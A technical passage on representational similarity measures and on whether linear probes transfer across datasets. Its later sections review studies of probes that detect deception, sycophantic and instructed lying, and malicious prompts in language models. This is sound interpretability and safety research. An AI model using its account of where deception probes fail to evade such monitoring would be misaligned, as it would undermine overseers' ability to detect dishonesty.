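All 204 pairings of language and vision models still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual kNN, but after calibration only mutual kNN clearly rises with capability. The paper therefore proposes the narrower hypothesis that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning that they increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other.

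The 204 pairings include only 12 language models, so they are weaker evidence against a trend in CKA than 204 independent pairings would be. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. The two calibrated versions of CKA also disagree, although both should have removed the same bias. The safer conclusion is that layer width and the search over layers produced most of the trend in CKA, but some trend may remain.

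### From a thousand items to 15 million

Calibration corrects the score for chance, but it can't show how the score would change with more data. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests this with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model. It keeps the 1,024 WIT items as queries and searches for their neighbours in increasingly large collections, called galleries. When the gallery grew from the original set to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

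Sampling error can't explain the fall in the average score from 0.135 to 0.008. With 1,024 independent queries, each scored between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.011 for the first average and 0.003 for the second.

Mutual kNN scores do not always drop sharply in a large gallery. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA given the same captions stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 with k = 1, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The score between DINOv2 and CLIP, a vision model from a different family, was lower but also fairly stable. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two, while the score between images and text fell about fiftyfold over the same range of gallery sizes.

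Despite this control, the fall in scores could still come from poor captions, because two language models receive identical captions, whereas a vision model receives an image with many details that the caption omits. To check, *Back into Plato's Cave* used new captions of about 500 words, written by a Gemini model, for a million images. The scores were higher but still fell as the gallery grew.

The score at 15 million items is harder to interpret than the one at a million, because the data source changed along with the sample size. The million items come from WIT, like the queries, while the 15 million come from LAION-400M, a collection of images and text from the web. The score had already fallen a lot within WIT, so the main finding doesn't depend on the score at 15 million.

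### Why the target changes with the size of the set

For most scores in the earlier sections, a larger sample gave a better estimate of the same quantity. This isn't true of mutual kNN with a fixed k, because the k nearest neighbours are a smaller fraction of a larger sample. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 points but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million.

Suppose that for each input x, B_X(x) is the region around x that contains the closest share q of the population in the first representation, and B_Y(x) is the same for the second. The average overlap is

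$$T(q)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[P\big(B_X(x)\cap B_Y(x)\big)\big]$$

where P is the share of the population inside both regions. For unrelated representations T(q) equals q, and for identical ones it is 1 at every q. Mutual kNN with k neighbours among n items roughly estimates T(k/n). Increasing n with k fixed therefore moves the estimate to a smaller q, and the score can fall even if every estimate is accurate. If k grows in proportion to n, as with k = n/100, the target stays the same.

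As a toy example, suppose two models agree perfectly on which of 50 equally common categories each item belongs to, but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. Then T(q) = 50q for any q below 1/50. If k = n/100, the score is 0.50 for a gallery of any size. If k is fixed at 10, the score falls from 0.49 for 1,024 items to 0.0005 for a million.

The real scores behaved similarly. With k = n/100, agreement between images and text stayed roughly constant as the gallery grew. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and that to converge on one representation they would have to agree on both.

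The toy example also suggests that the models share more than broad categories. If they shared only broad categories, a score of 0.135 on 1,024 items would fall in proportion to 1/n, to about 0.00001 on 15 million. The measured score was over 800 times that. Some of the excess may come from near-duplicates, such as two crops of the same photograph, which are close together in any representation. The researchers removed duplicates, but most of the matches they show from the largest galleries are duplicates they missed.

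Agreement weakened by the raw score but strengthened relative to chance. As the dataset grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while its ratio to the chance value rose from about 14 to about 12,000. (The paper gives the second ratio as about 800, which fits a million items.) Both changes occur because T(q) falls as q shrinks, but more slowly than chance does. For a claim that two representations are the same, the raw score is more relevant, because identical representations would score 1 at every q.

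The trend with capability also depends on q. On 1,024 items with k = 10, better language models were clearly more similar to DINOv2. On a million items, the trend disappeared with k = 10 but returned with k = n/100. The original finding therefore holds on a much larger dataset if it is stated in terms of the closest 1% of items.

The original study's trend holds less well for newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* fits a line to that study's 19 language models and uses it to predict the scores of 36 recent ones on the original 1,024 items. When models are ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests, the line predicts the recent models' scores less accurately than their average does. When models are ranked by text prediction or common-sense completion, the line keeps some predictive value.

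### Measuring agreement at several scales

An analyst can estimate how agreement changes with scale by adapting a procedure from *Back into Plato's Cave*.

1. Choose a fixed set of about 1,000 queries.
2. Build galleries of increasing size, each containing the queries and everything in the previous gallery. Remove near-duplicates first.
3. Do any rescaling or clipping of activations once, on the largest gallery, so that the positions of the items never change.
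4. For each query, find its nearest neighbours in each representation with k = 1, k = 10 and k = n/100, and average the overlap over the queries.
5. Repeat with two models that receive the same kind of input, to see how much of any fall is specific to the comparison.
6. Plot the scores against k/n.

Fixing the queries prevents each larger gallery from also changing which items the score averages over. If scores from different galleries lie on one curve in the last plot, the apparent effect of dataset size is an effect of scale. If they don't, the larger galleries probably also differ in content.

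The main results use the layers that matched best on 1,024 items, but other layers might match better in a larger gallery. Choosing the layers again at each gallery size, up to a million items, gave the same pattern.

### Several captions for one image

In the original data, each image has one caption. Real collections often have several captions for an image, or several images that fit one caption, and this can lower mutual kNN even if the models don't change.

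*Back into Plato's Cave* compares image and text representations on a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As the researchers added images, the nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. This happened because an image's nearest neighbours were increasingly other images of the same prompt, while each prompt counts only once on the text side, so its neighbours have to be other prompts. CKA on the same data stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

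Related items can therefore lower mutual kNN, although sentences from one template raised it. Ten images of one prompt lower it because they form a group in only one of the two models. Setting k = n/100 doesn't help here, since that score fell too. The analyst could keep one image per prompt, or she could count prompts instead of images as neighbours and include every prompt within a fixed distance of the query. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that a score of the second kind remained stable.

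### What counts as local agreement

The two 2026 papers disagree about what the surviving agreement shows. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls agreement local if it concerns which items are an item's 10 to 100 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. It contrasts this with agreement about distances, which it tests using a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar. After calibration, this version showed no agreement between images and text.

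*Back into Plato's Cave* objects that the closest 1% of a varied collection is a coarse neighbourhood. In a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images, a photograph of a car may have so few other cars nearby that both models place the same ones closest. Among millions of images, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose for the vision model and cars of the same make for the language model. On this view, the agreement that survived calibration is coarse too, and the two findings about local and global similarity describe the same overlap.

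The objection to the word "local" seems right, because the narrower hypothesis doesn't specify a scale and the trend disappears at a finer scale. The second step is less convincing. If CKA and mutual kNN measured the same coarse overlap, they should show the same trend with capability, but on the same 1,024 items only mutual kNN kept a strong trend. Coarse agreement about which items are near each other can evidently increase without CKA increasing to match.

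Short captions also limit the measured similarity between vision and language models. On the WIT images, CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 as generated captions became longer. Both levelled off at about 250 words. The original captions are shorter than any of the generated ones, so the calibrated scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* partly reflect how little information those captions contain.

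Further results from *Back into Plato's Cave* complicate its own account. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, it compares RSA between vision and language models with RSA between pairs of vision models. The cross-modal score was only 51–58% of the vision models' level for distances among all images, but 77–85% for distances within a single class, such as one breed of dog. For distances between class averages, it was 84% of the score for the least similar pair of vision models (0.79 against 0.94). By this measure, the models agree about details within a class roughly as well as they agree about the classes, which is hard to reconcile with a simple split between shared categories and unshared detail.

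### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Mutual kNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one metric shows a trend, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the two, the paper introduces a score that is meant to be global but ignores distances. For each representation, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which connects all n items using n − 1 links with the shortest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. After calibration, this score also rose with capability. Across the same 204 pairings, its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968.

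The paper then adds distances to both scores. Each shared link or neighbour counts as

$$\Big(\frac{\text{smaller distance}}{\text{larger distance}}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

instead of 1, after rescaling so that the two representations have comparable distances. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. At τ = 1, mutual kNN kept 85.6% of its original value and the tree score 83.0%. At τ = 0.01 they kept 5.8% and 5.5%, and the trend with capability became flatter in both. The paper concludes that what matters is whether a metric compares links or distances, much more than whether it is local or global.

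Two features of these scores weaken that conclusion. First, the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and one link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two items. At least half of the tree's links therefore join nearest neighbours, so the tree score is less global than its name suggests, and some of its correlation with mutual kNN comes from how the tree is constructed. Second, scores at small τ are high only when distances agree very closely. At τ = 0.01, a pair of distances that differ by 10% counts for less than 0.0001, and few practical claims need agreement that close. The result at τ = 1 suggests that distances agree fairly well, with the smaller distance very roughly 85% of the larger for a typical shared neighbour.

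The analysis uses the same 1,024 items and k = 10, so it doesn't address the objection about scale. On a larger set, the tree's links would also be shorter, and agreement might fall as it did for mutual kNN.

### The same models on 23 datasets

To check whether a similarity score holds for other kinds of data, an analyst needs datasets from other sources, not just more items from the same one. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measures how consistent similarity scores are for 64 vision models across 23 image datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. An analyst can repeat the method with any set of models.

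1. Choose the models and fix one layer for each.
2. From each dataset, take up to 10,000 images, keeping the proportions of the classes.
3. On each dataset, compute linear CKA for every pair of models. With 64 models this gives a list of 2,016 scores per dataset.
4. For two datasets, compute the Pearson correlation between their lists.
5. Repeat for every pair of datasets. With 23 datasets there are 253.
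6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 using only some of the model pairs, such as those with the same training objective, and compare the resulting correlations.

The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If two models are more alike than most on one dataset, they usually are on another, but there are many exceptions. The correlation is also not affected by changes that shift all pairs equally. If every CKA score were 0.3 lower on medical images than on photographs, the correlation would still be 1. It therefore supports claims about which models are more alike, but not claims about how alike they are.

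CKA scores varied most between datasets for pairs whose average score was in the middle of the range, and varied little for pairs with a very high or very low average. Some of this is unavoidable because CKA can't go above 1 or below 0. But the pattern became stronger when the researchers stretched the top of the scale, so the upper limit doesn't explain all of it. A CKA of 0.5 on one dataset is therefore an especially poor predictor of the score on another.

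The results also depended on the type of dataset. Collections of varied everyday photographs gave similar results to each other, but results from medical images and a dataset of aircraft correlated weakly with those from almost every other dataset.

The relation between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy also had similar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. So the idea that good models become alike seems to hold better for some kinds of images than for others.

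### The role of the training objective

The training objective affected consistency more than any other model property in the study. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text were the least consistent. Model size had some effect, and architecture had little.

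These properties are correlated across the 64 models. For example, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and no image-text model was trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers therefore picked six models, one convolutional network and one transformer for each type of objective, and compared each with the larger groups. The self-supervised group again gave the most consistent results. But for a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, supervised models were more consistent with each other than image-text models were, the reverse of the result for linear CKA.

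The spread of the scores offers another explanation. Suppose the typical similarities of model pairs have variance V, and each dataset adds its own deviations with variance E. The correlation between two datasets is then

$$\frac{V}{V+E}$$

If the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.80 for a group whose typical similarities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.50 for a group where it is 0.1, even though the scores are equally stable in both. Image-text models are all fairly similar to each other, so their similarities have little spread. Self-supervised models learn from very different tasks, which the paper mentions as a possible reason for their higher consistency. Reporting the standard deviation of each pair's score across datasets alongside the correlation would help show whether a low correlation comes from unstable scores or from little spread in typical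 similarities.

### When 10,000 images are enough

The limit of 10,000 images comes from a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers computed CKA with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images per class and measured how much the scores changed at each step. Linear CKA hardly changed beyond ten images per class, or 10,000 in total, but the version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30 per class to become stable.

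This makes 10,000 images a reasonable sample for linear CKA on a varied dataset like ImageNet, though much wider layers may need more. Plug-in scores are more inflated on smaller datasets, so some of the differences in scores between datasets could come from their sizes unless the analyst uses debiased CKA.

A stable score on ImageNet is also weak evidence of the score on other images. Linear CKA changed little between samples of ImageNet but considerably between datasets.

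The tense analyst can compare sampling error with dataset shift for her own networks. Her debiased CKA of 0.62 with network B had a standard error of 0.030, which gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.68. Suppose she repeats the comparison on four other collections of text and gets 0.55, 0.71, 0.48 and 0.66 (invented numbers). The five scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.09, three times the standard error on the first collection. If a sixth collection were another draw from the same range of collections, a 95% prediction interval for its score would be

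$$0.60\pm2.78\times0.09\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}$$

or about 0.33 to 0.88. The interval is wide because she has only five collections, however many sentences each contains. It is also only as good as her choice of collections, since researchers rarely pick datasets at random.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Similarity scores change between datasets partly because some of the similarity comes from the inputs. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will get similar activations in almost any network, and so will two sentences that share most of their words. Two networks can therefore give similar activations to the same pairs of inputs without having learned anything in common.

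Untrained layers make this easy to calculate. Suppose each of the d neurons in two layers computes a random weighted sum of the same input features, with separate random weights for every neuron. If the inputs have a participation ratio of γ (the effective number of directions in which they vary), the target value of linear CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{d+\gamma}$$

With 768 neurons, the similarity between the two layers is 0.97 on a dataset with γ = 20 and 0.72 on a more varied one with γ = 300, even though neither layer has learned anything.

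Neither debiasing nor calibrating against shuffled data removes this similarity, because it is part of the quantity being estimated. Shuffling destroys both inherited and learned agreement, so the shuffled baseline includes neither, and the calibrated score would still be close to 0.97.

In an experiment that seems to contradict this, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* passes the same normally distributed random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks and finds that calibrated CKA stays at zero. According to the formula, random linear layers score near zero only if the inputs vary in far more directions than the layers have neurons. Real images and text vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the result doesn't show that calibration removes inherited similarity for real data.

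The same paper describes an earlier remedy. Cui and colleagues (2022) used regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA. A simple version of this idea for RSA starts with a third table, containing the distances between the inputs themselves, such as differences in pixels or in word counts. Let r_XY be the correlation between the two networks' distance tables, and r_XZ and r_YZ their correlations with the input table. The correlation that remains after a linear regression on the input distances is

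$$\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

If the networks correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.70 with the input table, the correlation left after controlling for the inputs is 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22. So most of the apparent agreement could have come from the inputs.

The result depends on how the analyst measures similarity between inputs. Pixel differences miss much of what makes two photographs look alike, so some of the similarity that comes from the inputs would remain. If she used the activations of a third trained network as the input table, she would also remove structure that all three networks had learned. Comparing untrained copies of the two networks on the same data avoids that choice and shows how much similarity their architectures and inputs produce before training.

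## Whether probing findings survive a change of dataset

CKA scores changed considerably between image datasets, even though CKA has no fitted weights. A probe does, so its score can drop on a new dataset for two reasons. The layer may represent the property less clearly for the new inputs, or it may represent it just as clearly but in a direction the probe didn't learn from the old dataset. To tell which, an analyst has to test the old probe on the new dataset and also train a new probe on it.

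### Filling a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset.

1. Gather K datasets that label the same property, and split each by independent unit into a training part and a test part.
2. At one layer, train a probe on the first dataset's training part. Take the centring, any rescaling and the strength of regularisation from that part only.
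3. Score this probe, unchanged, on the test part of every dataset. The K scores form the first row.
4. Do the same for the other datasets.
5. For each dataset in turn, train a probe on the other K − 1 datasets and test it on the one left out.
6. Train one probe on all K datasets together and score it on each test part.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every layer.

With five datasets and 12 layers, this takes 11 probes per layer, or 132 in all, which is quick for linear probes.

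The diagonal of the table holds the usual scores, from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. If a layer scores 0.95 on the diagonal and 0.60 elsewhere, a linear probe can decode the property in every dataset, but the direction it learns from one dataset works poorly on the others. If a whole column is low, including its diagonal cell, the property is probably hard to decode from that dataset's inputs, or the labels are noisy.

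AUROC suits these tables because it depends only on the order of the probe's scores. If every sentence in a new dataset scores 3 points higher than it would have in the old one, the probe may classify them all as past tense. Its accuracy on balanced data would then be 50%, but its AUROC wouldn't change. Anyone who plans to use the probe with a fixed threshold also needs to check that the threshold transfers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a language model's reasoning will reach the right answer. The probes and their thresholds transferred well in both directions between two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

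The cells can be noisy. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, filled tables for five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets at one layer of Llama 3.2-3B. Their test sets had between 22 and 201 items. For a probe at chance, the standard error of AUROC with n₁ positive and n₀ negative items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

which is 0.13 for 22 balanced items and 0.04 for 201. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. Three of the five datasets come from a single benchmark, so some of the good transfer may reflect how its creators wrote the questions.

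### Leaving one dataset out

A probe trained on several datasets has a better chance of learning what they share, so step 5 is a fairer test of a general claim than any single row. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes the score for dataset i as

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big)$$

where the classifier f has trained on every dataset except D_i. Fomin applied this to linear probes that recognise malicious prompts, using 17 datasets. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912.

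Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so in cross-validation a probe could classify these correctly just by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy also fell by a weighted average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that had both labels, so this shortcut doesn't fully explain the drop.

AUROC also can't be calculated on a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets. The pooled figure compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another, so it also depends on whether the probes' scores are on the same scale. Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this problem, but a probe that flags everything gets 100% on an all-malicious dataset.

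*Beyond the Fold* (2026), which tests classifiers of facial movements, requires that no people, video frames, summary statistics or validation results from the held-out dataset influence training or the choice of settings. In a probing study, those settings include the layer. An analyst who computes leave-one-out scores at 12 layers and reports the best layer's average has used every dataset to choose that layer. For each held-out dataset, she should choose the layer by running a second round of leave-one-out on the remaining datasets. The chosen layer may well differ from one held-out dataset to the next. In Fomin's experiments, layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better overall than the final layer (82.3% against 81.8%), but no layer was best on every dataset.

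### Five datasets are five observations

Suppose the tense analyst trains a probe on layer 9 with her templates, then tests it on five other collections of 2,000 independent sentences each. The probe's AUROC is 0.95 on news, 0.92 on novels, 0.90 on letters, 0.70 on contracts and 0.28 on historical timelines (invented numbers). The timelines often use the present tense with past dates, so a probe that relied on time words would rank many of their sentences in the wrong order.

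Within any one collection, the standard error is only about 0.01. The five scores average 0.75 and have a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error across collections is

$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.13$$

If she combined only the errors within the collections, she would get a standard error below 0.005, which would be correct for the average over these five collections. For a claim about text in general, the collections are themselves a sample, and adding more sentences from the same five would barely change the 0.13.

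The usual 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.40 to 1.10, although AUROC can't exceed 1. The formula assumes that scores vary roughly normally between datasets, and five observations are too few to confirm this. The timelines contribute 70% of the squared deviations. Without them, the mean would be 0.87 and the standard error 0.06.

Bootstrapping the five collections gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.93. The interval stays within the possible range, but there are only 126 distinct resamples, and a third of draws omit the timelines. With five observations, the bootstrap also underestimates the variance of the mean by a fifth. Plotting the five scores is more informative than either interval.

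To compare two layers, a researcher with five collections should subtract one layer's AUROC from the other's within each collection and test the five differences. Even if layer 9 beat layer 5 in all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. She would need at least six collections to reach the 5% level with this test.

A full transfer table between five datasets has 20 off-diagonal cells, but they are not independent, because each dataset appears in eight of them. The jackknife can give a standard error for their average by removing one dataset's row and column at a time.

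### Truth probes and negated facts

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true from false statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated facts, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of fact. Each test set had 478 statements, so sampling error can't explain a change in AUROC from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

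A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an early layer has a feature s, which is 1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't, and a feature p, which is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement is true when the product sp is 1. On simple facts p is always 1, so s predicts truth perfectly, but on negated facts it predicts the opposite. A linear probe can't multiply two features, so at this layer it would stay at chance even if it were trained on both kinds of statement. If a later layer represents the product as a feature, a single linear probe on that layer can classify both kinds.

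Measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, a direction that reverses its meaning under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that keeps its meaning explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction that keeps its meaning explained the larger share.

An analyst who tested only simple facts would therefore conclude that any layer from 4 onwards is suitable for reading truth, while one who also tested negated facts would choose a middle layer. Averaging the AUROCs from the two test sets would hide this difference, because a layer that scores 1 on one set and 0 on the other averages 0.5, the same as a layer with no information about truth.

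Probes can still fail on new datasets when they are trained on a later layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the layer contained usable information that the first probe missed. At some layers, probes trained on plain statements also did much worse when the prompt put the same facts inside a question asking whether they were correct.

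### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Datasets can differ in what counts as honest, as well as in whether their statements are negated. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. At layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The other was expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt tells the model to act dishonestly, so a true statement counts as a lie.

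In the opposite direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This below-chance score makes more sense given that the true statements in its training data were labeled "lie". A probe that had learned only literal truth would score 0 on ordinary statements, while one that had learned nothing relevant to them would score 0.5. Reversing the training labels would turn 0.28 into 0.72. A low score in a transfer table can therefore occur because the label means different things in the two datasets.

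A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset often fails to find it. That seems right for these datasets, but the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, and a probe with 8,192 weights could combine several narrow directions into one that works on all of them. The researchers raise this possibility and warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception. Training on all but one kind of lying, then testing on the kind left out, would show more directly whether the direction is general.

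They also asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one transfers to the other's dataset. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data, Σ, worked much better:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

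It accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The close fit follows partly from how the measure is defined. The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, so if probe B separates those items almost perfectly and probe A's scores correlate strongly with B's, A must separate them well too. The measure also can't replace a transfer test, because training probe B requires labels from the new dataset, and the analyst could use those labels to measure transfer directly. It is still useful for showing that two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can give nearly the same answers.

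### When layer and dataset explain little of the variance

One large analysis seems to contradict these transfer failures. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each training example paired a factual statement with a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to be honest or dishonest. The researchers varied four choices and calculated how much of the variance in the probes' AUROC each one explained, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

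| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Such shares depend on the range of options that the researchers try. Suppose that changing the prompt moves AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that changing the layer independently moves it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The layer's share is

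$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.10^2+0.02^2}\approx 4\%$$

If the analyst adds early layers and the standard deviation between layers rises to 0.15, the layer's share becomes 69%, although the effect of the prompt hasn't changed.

On Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so they didn't cover early layers like those where the truth probes inverted. The small share for layers therefore applies only to these three and doesn't show that the choice of layer rarely matters.

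The training datasets were also unlikely to make much difference. Nearly all consisted of about 200 short factual statements, and each statement appeared with both an honest and a dishonest prompt, so its content couldn't predict the label. The prompts, however, define what the probe learns to detect. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 pairs of them, ranging from white lies to forgery. Seven pairs described behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and would have widened the spread between prompts if the analysis included them.

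Most importantly, the analysis varied the training dataset but scored every probe on the same validation items, drawn from three datasets. When the researchers later tested one standard probe on ten deception datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Including the test dataset as a fifth factor would probably have explained a large share of the variance. Probe results can therefore depend heavily on the test set even when the choice among similar training sets matters little.

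### Read speech and conversation

Pasad and colleagues (2024), who also used held-out PWCCA, compared speech models on different kinds of speech. One task was to decide whether two recordings contain the same word, using the distance between their average activations. They ran it on read speech from LibriSpeech and conversational speech from Switchboard.

The ranking of the models changed between read speech and conversations. WavLM-Large did worse than the smaller WavLM-Base on read speech but better on conversations. AV-HuBERT was the only model to score higher on conversations than on read speech, and it beat all the smaller models on conversations. Pasad and colleagues suggest that training data explain this, since AV-HuBERT was trained on TED talks and WavLM-Large on a mixture that included spontaneous speech, while the other models were trained on read speech. Some comparisons held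 in both domains. For example, HuBERT and WavLM beat wav2vec 2.0 in each. The shape of each model's layer-wise curve also stayed much the same.

On a second task, finding the boundaries between words, the layer-wise curves also mostly held when the dataset changed from LibriSpeech to another speech corpus, Buckeye. The exception was WavLM-Large, where more than half of the layers did drastically worse on Buckeye. The method places a boundary wherever neighbouring stretches of sound have very different activations. It trains no probe, but the researchers tuned a few settings on LibriSpeech for each layer, such as how large a difference counts as a boundary. They suspect that WavLM-Large's settings transferred badly. Retuning them on Buckeye would test this.

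The finding about layers is based on two domains per task and on comparing plots by eye. Correlating the curves from the two domains would make the comparison more precise, but two smooth curves that rise and then fall can correlate strongly even when their peaks are a few layers apart. Also reporting the best layer in each domain would show whether the peak moved.

### Which findings are more stable

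The safest finding seems to be that a linear probe can detect a property in a layer if the analyst trains a new probe for each dataset. Ying and colleagues got an AUROC above 0.95 this way on every dataset. Natarajan and colleagues got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten test datasets, including several where the standard probe did badly. Some of these scores may come from wording peculiar to one dataset, so they don't show that the probes detect the same thing each time.

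The shape of a layer-wise curve also seems fairly stable across datasets when the task stays the same and nothing fitted to the old dataset is reused, as in the word-matching comparison. It is less stable when the task changes. Poulis and colleagues found that newly trained probes could read simple facts from early layers but the truth of sums only from later ones.

When probes are tested on a new dataset, even the pattern of scores across layers can disappear. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) predicted language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. They trained five kinds of probe on every fifth layer of seven text-embedding models and scored them with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the training and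 test essays came from the same mix of collections, the average kappa was 0.587 and the middle layers did best. When they trained on all but one collection and tested on the one left out, the average fell to 0.379, and the best model and kind of probe changed irregularly from layer to layer.

Part of that fall probably comes from the measure, because the collections differ in typical proficiency. One of the English collections has only one of its 488 essays below the intermediate level B1, while the Italian one has only two of its 806 above it. On the mixture, a probe that recognised the collection and guessed its typical level would have a kappa above 0, but the same guesses would score 0 within any one collection. Training and testing new probes within each collection would separate this effect from a failure to transfer. However, the probes' average lead over a baseline that used only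 the lengths of essays, sentences and words also shrank, from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe's direction can look stable across datasets even when its accuracy isn't. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) trains probes to tell two framings of moral questions apart, leaving out one of four sources at a time. Accuracy on the held-out source was at least 0.90 for three sources, but the probe failed on the fourth, where both framings begin with nearly the same words. The probe trained without that source still had a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the one trained on all four. The paper takes this as evidence of a stable direction, but the two probes shared most of their training data, so their directions would tend to be similar anyway. Comparing probes trained on separate sources would be a stronger test.

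Simple text baselines make it easier to judge what a stable direction represents. *Rule vs. Consequence* also tests its probes on questions rewritten to remove the original templates. On these questions, two word-count classifiers fell from perfect accuracy to 0.500 and 0.438. The activation probe scored 0.594, which was better than both classifiers but worse than the 0.750 scored by a much simpler method, matching a handwritten list of keywords.

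Random guessing scores higher when there are fewer classes, which matters when comparing how well coarse and fine-grained probes transfer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that probes for the quality of maths answers transfer better between datasets when they predict two classes than when they predict scores from 1 to 5. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were roughly 35–62% for two classes and 10–25% for five. If the classes were balanced, random guessing would give about 50% and 20%, so these figures are weak evidence that either kind of probe transferred.
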